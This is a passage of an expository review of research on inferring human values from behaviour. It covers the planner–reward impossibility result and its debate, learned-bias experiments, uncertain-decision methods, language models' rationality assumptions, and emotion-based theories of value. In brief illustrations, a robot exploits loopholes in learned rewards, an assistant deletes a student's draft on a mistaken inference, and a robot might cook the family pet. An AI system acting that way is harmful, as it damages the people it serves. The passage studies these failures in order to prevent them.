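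We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But we could still describe Ruth as indifferent from Monday to Wednesday and greedy for the rest of the week. This description splits her policy between the planner and the reward function, so it meets the requirement, yet it is no more sensible than the degenerate pairs.

### What remains a conjecture

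Proposition 7 does not show that a degenerate pair is simpler than the intended pair, the decomposition that people would judge reasonable. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the two pairs differed by 20 bits, the prior would favour the shorter one by about a million to one, whether that was the intended pair or the degenerate one.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, Conjecture 9, that the complexity of a reasonable decomposition is not close to the minimum. They give three informal arguments for it but can't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

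Human biases are intricate. A full decomposition has to specify how much each person anchors on irrelevant numbers in each situation, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because they imply that Ruth either makes no mistakes or is equally mistaken in everything she does.

They also argue that which decompositions are reasonable depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices conflict with expected utility theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. If the same policy can support several reasonable decompositions, choosing one takes information that the policy doesn't contain.

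*Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes a bidder who values one kind of chocolate at €40 and another at €30, and who is prone to anchoring. Suppose the bidder offers €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark. These may be the bidder's real valuations, or the bidder may value dark at €40 and milk at €30, and anchoring may have shifted each bid by €10. The bids are the same under both explanations, so we need one more bit of information to choose between them.

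Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this is only indirect evidence that no such way exists.

The reviewer at first found the corresponding assumption in the draft strong and unjustified, then raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

### Would the argument defeat physics too?

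In October 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the same reasoning would stop physicists from discovering the laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C such that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate solutions. The universe could have started empty, with a single law stating that E happens, or the initial conditions could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Both solutions are almost as short as the shortest description of E. The true laws are also complicated, and physicists have not finished finding them, yet many people trust that simplicity would eventually identify them.

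Kokotajlo then proposed that the intended pair might be the simplest way to generate the person's behaviour, which Conjecture 9 denies. Proposition 7 would still hold, but the shortest description of the policy would be "apply this planner to this reward function". Since each degenerate pair contains a description of the policy, it would then contain the intended pair plus a few extra instructions, and a strict preference for simplicity would reject it.

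On this view, the informal arguments don't support the conjecture. Human biases are intricate, so the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and only their relative complexity matters. The intended pair also contains more information than the policy, but so does every other way of generating the policy, including the shortest.

Armstrong replied that physicists and preference learners have different goals. A physicist with unlimited intelligence and data could predict everything, and that would complete the task. An observer with the same advantages could predict everything Ruth does but would still have to decide which of her actions were mistakes.

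*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* develops this reply with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers who believed this theory would build the same satellites, so nobody needs to refute it. Two theories of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but a machine that acts on the wrong one may do great harm. One comment on the post describes someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. Drinking coffee might be the mistake, in which case a helpful machine would reduce it. Or avoiding heroin might be the mistake, since the person would want more after trying it. Either theory fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable account of the person's errors.

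Kokotajlo answered that physicists want more than predictions. They also ask what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, and the law "E happens" absurdly implies that nothing would have changed. This is a fair point about degenerate laws, but physicists can test many counterfactual claims by experiment. Experiments can't separate Ruth's decompositions, because all of them predict the same result in every experiment.

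### Bias, sign and the number of assumptions

Armstrong also gave a more precise argument for the conjecture. The intended pair determines both Ruth's policy and how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants, so its program must be at least about as long as the shortest program that outputs both. Armstrong compared this to compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two largely unrelated pictures has to be larger than a file that unpacks into only one of them. The intended pair is therefore more complex than the degenerate ones unless a short calculation can derive Ruth's mistakes from her policy.

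Kokotajlo thought this assumed the point in dispute. If the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, anyone who finds that program needs almost nothing more to identify the mistakes. Armstrong accepted that this was possible but counted the failure to find such a calculation as evidence against it. That evidence is fairly weak, because nobody has had a complete human policy to compress and no general method finds the shortest program for an object.

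Their disagreement about the sign-flipped pair is easier to assess. Armstrong argued that we can't use Occam's razor to choose between (p, R) and (−p, −R), because they are about equally complex. Kokotajlo replied that we can turn any theory into an equivalent one by adding two inversions that cancel, and that a search for simple theories finds the original first because the second version has extra steps.

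This works if the friends' explanation is the shorter version and its twin contains the extra minus signs, but we have no guarantee of that. Economists describe people as maximising utility, while engineers often describe a controller as minimising cost, and neither description is longer. In a language built around minimising, the flipped pair might be shorter. A difference of a few bits that depends on the choice of language is a poor basis for deciding whether a machine should give people what they want or the opposite.

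Armstrong said that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, and was more worried about the many pairs that are almost as bad, such as the one that splits Ruth's week. Excluding those takes more information, and Armstrong expected that anyone who excluded them all would in effect have specified the intended pair by hand. Nobody in the exchange proved this, and it is a more pessimistic view than that of Armstrong and Mindermann, who hope that a few minimal assumptions will let a learner infer the rest from enough data.

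Another participant suggested that people's own statements could exclude the degenerate pairs. Ruth might say that she wishes she ate more salad, which seems to be evidence against the theory that she wants nothing. Armstrong answered that speaking is also behaviour. The indifferent planner predicts her statement, just as it predicts that she will choose the doughnut. To treat the statement as a report of her wants, an observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

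### There may be no reward function to find

The comparison with physics is also weak because people may not have a reward function that drives what they do. One participant doubted that a search for simple theories would find laws that correctly predict what would have happened in other circumstances. If it did, this participant would expect that to be because the universe really runs on such laws, but would be astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove their behaviour. If none does, the shortest program for Ruth's behaviour may describe neurons, hormones and memories without any part that corresponds to her values.

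Kokotajlo also doubted that the intended pair is the simplest generator of behaviour, but thought the paper had failed to rule this out. Kokotajlo expected a better theory of the mind to have many components. People would then have to debate which components a machine should serve and which it should improve on, and simplicity might not settle that debate.

Simplicity can still help with smaller questions. Kokotajlo described someone who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and chooses ineffective charities. We could keep the claim by explaining each of these facts separately, but it is simpler to suppose that this person wants to look generous. Most people would find that convincing, and it seems to be a real case of inferring a motive by Occam's razor. But people who reason this way are comparing two familiar human motives, and they have already excluded planners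 that ignore or reverse the motive.

### What each side has to assume

Nobody in the exchange refuted Theorem 1 or the basic constructions behind Propositions 7 and 8. The dispute is about whether simplicity alone would select a harmful decomposition. Armstrong can conclude that it would only if the intended pair is more complex than the simplest alternatives. For simplicity to select the intended pair, the shortest description of a person's behaviour has to contain a planner and a reward function, and the division between them has to match the one that people would endorse. A short program might meet the first condition but still put Ruth's love of sugar in the wrong component.

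Armstrong's assumption seems more plausible, since nothing about evolution required brains to have two such neatly separated parts. But it is still a conjecture about something nobody can compute.

Values could still be knowable if the conjecture is true, but an observer would have to add a normative assumption about what counts as a value or an error, because behaviour and a preference for simplicity would not be enough to derive them. *Supervised Reward Inference* accepts this and notes that methods based only on behaviour already rely on strong assumptions about the planner.

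An assumption about one half of the pair can reveal a lot about the other. Rawat and Rust mention a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about where to aim their serves. The researchers could do this because they assumed the reward was winning the game and restricted the form those beliefs could take. Few people would dispute that tennis professionals want to win, though their behaviour alone doesn't prove it.

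*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests replacing the preference for simplicity with an assumption of resource rationality, under which people make good use of limited time and thought. This assumption would count heavily against the theory that Ruth systematically does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas, which could explain many biases as efficient responses to the environments in which humans evolved. They thought this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

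People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation. Ruth's friends never considered that she might be trying to avoid everything she does. If a programmer could write down the assumptions that led them to ignore that possibility, a machine could use them too, perhaps together with information about how Ruth's mind reaches decisions.

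## Extra information that can separate values from biases

If a game pays Ruth a fixed sum for every point, we can assume she wants points and treat whatever loses her points as a mistake. An observer who learns how she goes wrong in the game might then correct for the same errors at lunch, where we don't know what she wants. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on simulated people in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They had a neural network learn the whole planner from examples, without giving it a list of biases.

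They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A learner that allows only for noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead the learner. If it attributes the late nights to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that the student enjoys them, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

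### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption rules out planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but not one that always pursues the opposite of what the person wants. They therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

The known-rewards algorithm starts with 7,000 tasks in which the observer knows both the person's reward function and the resulting policy. It trains the network to turn those rewards into those policies. It then keeps the network fixed and, for each of 1,000 new policies, searches for the rewards that would make the network produce that policy.

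The near-optimality algorithm is not given any known rewards and assumes that the person plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner on simulated tasks, then uses this network to make an initial guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour. Because the search starts from good planning, it tends to explain the behaviour as that of a roughly competent planner.

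The simulated people moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Some discounted hyperbolically, either naively or with foresight. Others were short-sighted, or were over- or underconfident that a move would take them where they intended. These five biased types and an unbiased one each had a noisy version, which made 12 types. To score an algorithm, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

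| Simulated person | Network that assumes optimality | Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | Known rewards | Near-optimality | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
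| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than giving the same network a fixed assumption. But the network only approximates planning. The exact planner in the last column replaces it with a direct calculation that assumes near-perfect planning. For people without noise, it scored between 96% and 99% on four of the five biases, even though its assumption was wrong. Neither learning algorithm exceeded 92% on any of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that using an approximate planner hurt performance far more than learning the bias helped.

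That conclusion holds only for people who make no random errors. With noise, the exact planner's score fell below 10% for two of the six types, and its average over all 12 was well below that of either learning algorithm. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might have done well throughout, but the published results do not include one. The task was also easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works as long as the person eventually reaches the best square, because a machine can then go there and stay. But the smoker who wants to quit may never reach the outcome she prefers.

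The near-optimality algorithm depends heavily on its starting point. Without that initial training in good planning, it recovered only 2.6% of the reward, yet it predicted 72% of the unbiased person's moves in new mazes, more than any other method. The exact planner, which recovered 98% of the reward, predicted only 26%. Many squares have several equally good moves, which keeps these prediction rates low. Even so, the result is a practical case of the impossibility theorem, because the algorithm fit behaviour well but recovered almost no information about values.

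### What later work changed

*Supervised Reward Inference* uses the same kind of examples as the known-rewards algorithm but avoids the approximate planner, because it maps behaviour straight to rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it scored close to the maximum for every type of person and always did at least as well as the known-rewards algorithm. Other methods can therefore avoid the drop in performance that approximate planning caused in the 2019 method.

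Another experiment in the paper used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a destination. The demonstrations showed the arm only reaching towards the destination, without touching the object. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Programs that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

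In a simpler reaching task, systematic errors hurt learning less than noise did. If a demonstrator always aims at the mirror image of the target, a learner trained on enough examples with known targets can correct for even this strong bias and find the target exactly. But some information about the target is lost if the demonstrator often aims at random.

However, the method needs many examples. On a harder version of the object task, reducing the number of practice tasks from 1,280 to 80 lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.50. When the labelled examples did not cover every situation the robot might explore, the learned rewards sometimes had loopholes that the robot exploited. The method is guaranteed to make the best possible use of the data only if people behave the same way in training and in use.

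Some researchers estimate preferences and flaws in decision-making together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing strategic games, and finds that it works better on most measures than assuming near-perfect planning. The paper cautions that such a method could count a player's wrong expectations about the others as a preference.

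For human values, the main difficulty is finding tasks with known rewards. An experimenter can set Ruth's reward in a game by paying her for points, but can't set what she wants for lunch. The observer has to use the planner learned from the game to interpret her choices at lunch, and Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. If Ruth is patient in the game but impulsive around doughnuts, the observer will assume she is patient at lunch too, and will infer from her choosing a doughnut that she wants it.

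### Decisions under uncertainty

When a decision has a right answer that the person doesn't yet know, an observer can learn about their priorities from how they trade off possible mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of quarantine. Nobody would quarantine a traveller cleared by a perfectly accurate test, so that decision reveals nothing about anyone's priorities. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people who care more about public health will decide differently from people who care more about freedom of movement.

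Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one. Let c be the cost of treating someone who is not, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so we can make them add up to one. The doctor should treat if the expected cost of treatment is no higher than the expected cost of sending the patient home:

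$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q \ge c$$

The probability at which the doctor starts treating patients therefore reveals c. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 20% has a c of 0.2 and considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, all doctors would make the same decisions, so no amount of data would reveal c.

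The observer needs enough patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see m decisions, where

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

and p_c measures how common such borderline patients are. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and about 185 patients are enough to find c to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, the observer needs about 1,850.

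### When the doctor ignores some of the evidence

The method can also work for doctors who decide badly. Suppose a hurried doctor with a c of 0.2 looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and sends home a patient whose risk is 15% on those two measures but 90% with the heart trace included. An observer who assumes that the doctor used all the evidence must conclude that c is above 0.9, which would make an unnecessary treatment more than nine times as bad as a missed heart attack. An observer who knows which measures the doctor used calculates the risk from those alone and infers only that c is above 0.15. As more decisions come in, this observer finds the true value of c about as quickly as they would for a perfect doctor.

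Laidlaw and Russell prove this for decision rules that change in only one direction. This condition means that if the doctor came to worry more about missed heart attacks, the best available rule would add patients to the treatment list without dropping any. Rules that use a fixed subset of the evidence meet the condition.

The observer may also not know which evidence the doctor ignores. The decisions can still reveal both the neglected evidence and c, but the number needed now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions. This case also requires, roughly, that a small change in this doctor's priorities doesn't abruptly change how closely a doctor using different evidence could mimic this one. Laidlaw and Russell describe a case where this condition fails and the observer can't recover c.

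Even with unlimited data, the observer needs to know what form the doctor's errors take, not just that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal. Here, the doctor errs because they use limited evidence, but they make the best use of it.

The doctor must also weigh probabilities correctly. Suppose a doctor with a c of 0.2 reacts to a 10% risk as if it were 20%. The doctor starts treating at 10%, so the observer infers a c of 0.1, which more than doubles the apparent importance of a missed heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell leave such distortions to later work. They also assume that the observer knows the true risks and that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones. The second assumption is normative and rules out the theory that the doctor wants patients to die.

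The method can estimate c separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance. A difference would show that the doctor applies a different standard to each group, but not whether the doctor endorses this or would be ashamed to discover it.

### Looking inside the decision process

Two people can make the same choice by different calculations, and the calculation may show what they want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is very unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money.

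Alice may have called because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may have called because she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is sensible under either one, given what she believes in each case about who will win.

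The appendix gives two short programs that Alice's mind might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both programs receive the same information and return "call", but anyone who could read the code would know whether she wanted money or love.

This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If the variable called "chance of winning" in the money program tracked Bob's chance of winning, the same code would describe a woman trying to lose. Brains don't have labelled variables, so we would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system get their meaning.

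Experiments can help with part of it. We could vary Alice's cards while keeping Bob's behaviour fixed, then vary Bob's behaviour while keeping the cards fixed, and see which patterns respond. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) did a related check on a language model, fitting a model of belief and choice to its behaviour and then examining the activity inside its network. In one example game, the activity moved towards the correct option when the language model reasoned at length and did not move when it didn't, as the fitted model predicted. The researchers knew which option was correct, which made the activity much easier to interpret.

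Even if we found a pattern that represents Bob's chance of winning, we would still not know which patterns count as wants. The smoker presumably has one internal state that favours the cigarette and another that favours quitting. An observer who could read both perfectly would need a further assumption to decide which to serve. Armstrong has proposed using people's emotional reactions for this.

We might watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she calls only when her hand is better, most people would conclude that she wants money, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this conclusion also relies on normative assumptions.

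### What people assume about one another

People share assumptions about one another, and a machine might learn these without anyone writing them down. Ruth's friends could look at many cases and say what each person wanted and where that person went wrong, and the machine could learn to judge new cases as the friends do.

The machine would then learn the friends' errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people fail to notice some of their own biases.

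Language models learn from large amounts of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may already have absorbed these assumptions. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on predicting people's choices and on inferring preferences from those choices.

For the predictions, they used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. When they asked GPT-4o to reason step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, closer to what the humans had chosen.

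The language models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, someone who chooses that sweet over two others together seems to like it a lot. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, the correlation was 0.87, higher than GPT-4o's correlation with any of the rational models the researchers tried.

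The models had therefore learned to interpret choices as people do. In this task, people's interpretations were close to those of the Boltzmann-rational model, since applying Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula produced rankings for sweets that had a correlation of 0.98 with the human rankings. People who choose irrationally still interpret other people's choices as rational. A learner that also assumed rationality could mistake a person's distorted sense of probability for an extreme dislike of collisions, as in the example of the robot and the pedestrians.

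But nobody had a reason to suspect irrationality in the choices of sweets. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, people who saw a walker pass a doughnut shop did mention temptation and false beliefs. Liu and colleagues did not test whether language models would do the same. They also had no human predictions for the gambles, so we can't tell whether people would have overestimated each other's rationality as much as GPT-4o did.

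Liu and colleagues suggest treating matching human expectations and matching human behaviour as separate goals. In preference learning, the planner has to match behaviour, while human expectations are more useful for deciding which actions to call mistakes.

### Newer models and human text

Research from 2026 mostly examines how language models make their own choices, which is weaker evidence about how they judge people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default, with little loss aversion. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collects studies of strategic games, including some in which models play closer to the game-theoretic solution than people do.

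Other results show that these models are not simply rational. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one when the context suggested pleasure, such as a treat, as when it suggested a practical purchase. Context moves people's choices in the same direction, and the researchers tested a theory that this happens because people in a mood for treats pay more attention to quality and less to price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes, so similar choices came from different calculations, as with Alice's two programs.

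*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models copy biased behaviour even from descriptions that explicitly call it biased, and that scientific studies of human error could therefore make the models' choices worse. Training on records of human choices is not a reliable remedy either. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* tested Centaur, a family of models trained on such records, and found that they performed near chance and did not use the human strategy.

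A system can use a language model's knowledge of people without relying on the model for the final judgement. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model suggests preferences a person might have and predicts how someone with each preference would probably act. The system then compares these predictions with what the person did and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference. The tests resemble Evans and colleagues' simulated town.

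This gives the observer a starting list of plausible motives. A language model asked about her lunch would probably suggest a taste for doughnuts or a weakness for sugar before less plausible motives. But if it also predicted that she would act as rationally as GPT-4o predicted people would when gambling, the system would count each doughnut as strong evidence that she prefers doughnuts to salad.

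## Emotions as the source of values or as evidence of them

Some researchers think human values are built out of emotion. If so, a theory of emotion could be used to determine whether a smoker's craving or her regret reflects what she values. Others use emotion only as evidence of what a person wants, so a machine could ignore the emotion once it knew what the person wanted.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

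Economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and returns a choice. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that this works for prediction but can't represent inner conflict. In a game called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. In a black-box model, this would count as a preference for fewer treats.

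Sotala's alternative relies on the difference between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Reward comes from what is happening now, such as eating or getting hurt. The value of a situation, as in the Bellman equation, also includes the discounted future rewards a person can expect from it.

Sotala describes people with a fear of snakes who become anxious about zoo invitations, and then about any situation that could lead to one. Their fear spreads much as a learning program passes a bad value back to earlier situations. Suppose meeting a snake is worth −10 to someone, nothing else matters, and the discount factor is 0.9. Standing outside the reptile house, one step earlier, is then worth −9, and an invitation to the zoo, one step before that, −8.1.

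On this theory, the brain groups situations that lead to similar rewards, forms a concept for each group, and attaches affect, a good or bad feeling, to the concept. A person's values are the concepts that carry affect, and some concepts keep their affect after the original reward is gone. Someone who came to love the sea on happy childhood holidays may still value it decades later, even if they no longer have anyone to go with.

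If affect encodes value, it should change with the state of the body, and there is some evidence that it does. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats short of salt like it and want it, and they start wanting it before they have tasted it in that state. This supports the claim that affect encodes value in the brain, but it doesn't show that a machine should satisfy whatever preferences come with good affect.

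Sotala also has to decide how to weigh wanting something, in the sense of craving it, against liking it when it comes. The two depend on different brain processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala puts liking first, on the intuition that things people want without liking resemble compulsions. Under this rule, the smoker's craving for cigarettes isn't part of her values if she no longer enjoys them, but if she does enjoy them, her enjoyment counts in favour of smoking. Sotala calls the choice a preliminary conjecture. It is a normative assumption, since brain research can separate wanting from liking but can't show which deserves more weight.

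Sotala's learner would first find out what the person experiences as rewarding, including food, emotional reactions and moral intuitions, whereas IRL starts from the person's choices. It would then map the person's concepts and the affect attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it would simulate the person living with it and estimate how much they would come to value it. It would also check its own plans against the map. If the person hated the idea of a machine rewriting their brain to make them easier to please, the learner would rule that plan out.

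This learner needs to measure affect, which records of choices don't contain. Sotala accepts that the theory isn't specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. The theory can represent the smoker's wish to quit as bad affect attached to the idea of being a smoker, but it can't yet explain why she keeps buying cigarettes.

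### Inherited emotions as a starting guess

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values informally into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part they use the work of Panksepp and Biven in affective neuroscience, which studies how brains produce emotion. Panksepp and Biven describe seven systems that humans share with other mammals:

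- Seeking drives exploration and the search for food and shelter.
- Rage directs an animal against a specific threat.
- Fear first makes an animal freeze, and may then make it flee.
- Lust leads to courtship and reproduction.
- Care produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones.
- Panic, or grief, is the pain of separation, which drives animals back to company.
- Play helps young animals form bonds and learn skills.

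Sarma and Hay propose these systems as a prior for IRL, meaning the learner's assumptions about what people want before it has watched anyone. They imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't know that the family loves it. A robot that expected mammals to care for their companions would be less likely to cook the pet.

A prior that favours the right answer reduces the number of observations a learner needs. Suppose the robot is deciding whether the family keeps the dog for company or for meat, and each observation is twice as likely if the dog is kept for company. The robot needs seven observations to become 99% sure that the dog is a companion if it starts from even odds, but only four if its prior favours company by nine to one. Sarma and Hay argue that a learner that needs fewer examples also has fewer chances to do harm while it is learning.

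The prior would also exclude some of the absurd theories that fit any behaviour. A learner that expects parents to care for their children won't conclude that a mother who feeds her son wants him to starve and always acts against her own goals. But the prior is too coarse to show what Ruth wants for lunch, because seeking could lead her to the doughnut or the salad. The learner still needs a model of her planner to decide whether she gives in to temptation.

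Sarma and Hay hope that shared emotions will also make disagreements easier to resolve. They describe two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food and the other for Italian, but if the first really wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. Some conflicts between cultures may have the same structure. But a shared drive can also cause conflict, as when two animals want the same territory.

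*Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018) presents a later version of the scheme with three parts: the reward systems that all mammals share, human elaborations of them such as storytelling and gift giving, and what people have arrived at by thinking about their values. This version leaves more room for someone to feel an inherited urge and reject it.

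Scientists disagree about whether the seven systems exist in the form Panksepp described, as Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) explain in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*. Some researchers, including Panksepp, trace emotions to evolutionary programs that many species share. Others, such as Barrett, argue that people construct their emotions largely through social inference. Barrett also suggests that the animal research may rest on questionable interpretations of studies with uncertain methods.

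The outcome of this dispute matters because a wrong prior slows learning. If the robot's prior had favoured the meat theory by nine to one, it would have needed ten observations instead of seven. Sarma and colleagues therefore want researchers to replicate the most important findings before anyone designs a system around them. Sotala's theory depends less on the outcome, since any concept can carry affect, whether the emotion behind it is inherited or learned.

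### Using emotion to tell a value from a bias

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that emotions can help decide which influences on a choice count as values. He argues this through a thought experiment whose first two versions are much like the chocolate example. In the first, buyers hear a random number in a calm classroom, and in the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the buyers also know that the whole exchange, including what they decide to pay, will be broadcast to the world.

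Suppose the offer shifts by €10 in all three versions. Armstrong would call the first shift a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. The shifts differ in whether the influence behind them matters to people. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, because appetite changes during the day. A random number has no such connection to anything people care about.

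Armstrong uses emotion to find these connections. An anchoring experiment is normally set up to keep strong feelings out, so a shift in the offer is unlikely to express anything deep. An insult provokes anger or shame, and a broadcast adds the judgement of other people, which most of us accept as a good reason to act differently. People also explain themselves through a few complex emotions such as shame, joy and doubt. They tend to dismiss an isolated preference that fits none of these as a quirk or compulsion they could lose without becoming a different person.

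The proposal is therefore that developers first choose the emotions and the stories about themselves that people consider important, and train a learning system to recognise them. The system then studies what people say about their values and about the reliability of such statements. It also asks its own questions, and interprets the answers using the categories people gave it at the start. A shopping assistant built this way would ignore the random number, but it might pay €10 more to avoid a seller who had insulted its owner.

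Armstrong accepts that the system would still learn from human labels and that other cultures would draw the lines differently. One reader pointed out that a person could in principle enjoy being anchored and pay for it like any other pleasure. We call anchoring a bias because people don't in fact care about it, which is a claim about human psychology.

Strength of feeling alone is also an unreliable guide to what people value. The smoker's craving may be the strongest emotion of her day, while a man who pays into a pension every month may feel nothing about it. A rule that gave more weight to stronger emotions would favour the cigarette over the pension. Armstrong's appeal to people's stories about themselves could correct this if the smoker describes her craving as a compulsion, but the correction would then come from her description rather than from the strength of her feeling.

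### Inferring desires from expressions

A learner that uses emotions as evidence has to infer a desire from an emotional expression. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, studied how people do this. In their main story, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her co-worker John often flies. She may want John to live or to die, and she may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned what had happened to John, saw a picture of Grace's face, and rated how plausible each combination of belief and desire was.

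The researchers compared these ratings with a model that works backwards by Bayes' rule:

$$P(B,D \mid O,R_0,R_1) \;\propto\; P(R_1 \mid B,D,O)\;P(R_0 \mid B,D)\;P(B,D)$$

B is Grace's belief, D is her desire and O is the outcome. R₀ is her expression before she knows the outcome, and R₁ is her expression afterwards.

Suppose John has died and Grace looks happy. She may have wanted him dead or alive, and she may have expected him to die or to live. If these four combinations were equally likely at first, and a happy face is 16 times as likely when she wanted him dead, the probability that she did is 16/17, or 94%. We can tell little from her happy face about what she expected, since she might look happy whether or not she expected the news. But suppose she looked unhappy before the news, and an unhappy face is nine times as likely when she expects to be disappointed. The probability that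 she wanted John dead and thought he was safe is then about 85%.

People reasoned in much the same way. The 52 who saw only the final expression correctly inferred Grace's desire in all eight versions of the story, but picked the right combination of belief and desire in only two. The researchers had expected signs of surprise to reveal her beliefs, but people made little use of them. Another group, who also saw her earlier expression, rated the right combination highest in all eight versions. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) found a similar weakness in children of about five. When a character's expression stayed positive or stayed negative, the children could infer the desire but not consistently the belief.

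In a second story, Grace caused the outcome herself, and even people who saw both expressions failed to work out her beliefs when her action was unlikely for someone with those beliefs and desires. The model made similar mistakes, and its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.95 or higher in every experiment.

The "right" combination in these experiments is the one the researchers had in mind when they made the pictures. They assumed that Grace would look happy if she got what she wanted. Real faces are harder to read, because people smile politely at presents they dislike. The experiments therefore show that people share a theory of how desires produce expressions and apply it consistently.

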